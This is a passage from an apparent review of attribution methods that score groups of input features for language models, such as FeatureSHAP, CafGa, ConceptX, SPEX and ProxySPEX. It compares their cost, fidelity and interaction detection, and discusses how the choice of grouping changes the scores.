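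The case for FeatureSHAP is much stronger on speed and price. FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds and $0.002 per prompt to explain code written by GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP.

Vitale and colleagues suggest using the scores to shorten prompts by cutting segments with little influence. This is risky at a sampling ratio of 0, because two segments that state the same requirement both get low scores, and a developer who cuts both loses the requirement. The researchers also propose adapting FeatureSHAP to program repair but have not tested this, so there are no group scores yet to compare with the ranking of comment types.

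### Letting people or word lists choose the units

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users mark the groups themselves, then scores them with KernelSHAP. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences gave a fidelity of 0.77 on a deletion test. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", fidelity rose to 0.96.

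The higher figure doesn't mean the sentence scores were wrong. The test counts deleted words, so with smaller groups it can delete the decisive phrase without also deleting the rest of the sentence.

Four experts then compared explanations that people had made in CafGa with those from MExGen and the partition explainer. They found the human-made ones most helpful in 64% of comparisons, against 28% for MExGen and 8% for the partition explainer. The study is very small, and it again measures how convincing the explanations are. Users can also keep redrawing the groups until the heatmap shows what they expected.

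*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) reduces the number of players in another way. Its method, ConceptX, scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leaves all other words in place. To score a word, it can delete the word or replace it with a neutral word or an antonym. It can also measure how much each word moves the response towards a chosen theme, instead of measuring similarity to the original response.

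Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 prompts designed to produce gender stereotypes, each ending in "You are a woman." or "You are a man." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. This is evidence that ConceptX is more accurate only if the gender word shaped each response, which they acknowledge isn't certain.

ConceptX doesn't score function words, so it can leave out the word that matters. When the researchers deleted the top-scoring word from movie reviews, ConceptX did slightly better than TokenSHAP for Mistral 7B but worse for Gemma 3 4B. They think Gemma relies more on words like "not" and "without". In the "not bad" example, ConceptX would never score "not" and would keep it in place whenever it scored "bad". If it scored "bad" by deleting it, the word would get +0.4 and appear as positive in the heatmap.

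### Finding the combinations that the model uses

In all these methods, a person or a fixed rule chooses the groups. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the combinations of words or sentences that affect the model's output. For any set of words or sentences, it compares the average output when an even number of members are missing with the average when an odd number are missing. If the set has two or more members, a large difference means that its members interact.

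A long text contains too many sets of parts to check them all, so SPEX assumes that only a few sets matter. It chooses which parts to mask using patterns from error-correcting codes. Each important set then affects the outputs in a recognisable way, which lets SPEX identify it. This works for inputs with about 1,000 parts, while earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part a single score.

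SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They found that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large set matters, smaller sets within it usually matter too. They therefore fit decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extract the interactions from the trees.

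Interactions can be hierarchical even when their parts are useless on their own. If a model needs three sentences together and any two are worthless, the even-and-odd comparison still finds an effect for every pair and every single sentence. But both papers give good evidence that interactions account for much of what language models do with long inputs. A researcher could use either method to check whether the strongest interactions fall within the planned categories or across them.

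### Choosing between groupings

Group values tend to be closer to removal effects than token scores are. With five groups, removing one group from the full input gets a fifth of the weight, far more than removing a single token gets in a long text. But the comparison made with all the other groups missing also gets a fifth, and for a bug fixer this could mean a comment with no code to repair. Keeping the code in every run avoids that problem. Researchers still have to choose what replaces a missing group, as in any other ablation.

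Jullum and colleagues describe two ways of grouping features, by type or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can be useful.

The choice of grouping matters most when categories overlap. In the earlier example, a comment and a method name supply the same information. Grouping by type gives them 0.3 each, although removing either one changes nothing. Grouping by dependence puts them in one group with a score of 0.6, which is exactly what the model loses when both are removed. But a single score can't show whether the model relies more on comments or on names.

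Researchers don't have to choose a grouping in advance. If they run the model on all combinations of the narrowest categories, those runs include all the ones needed for any broader grouping. They can then merge categories, recompute the scores from the same runs, and report where the ranking changes.
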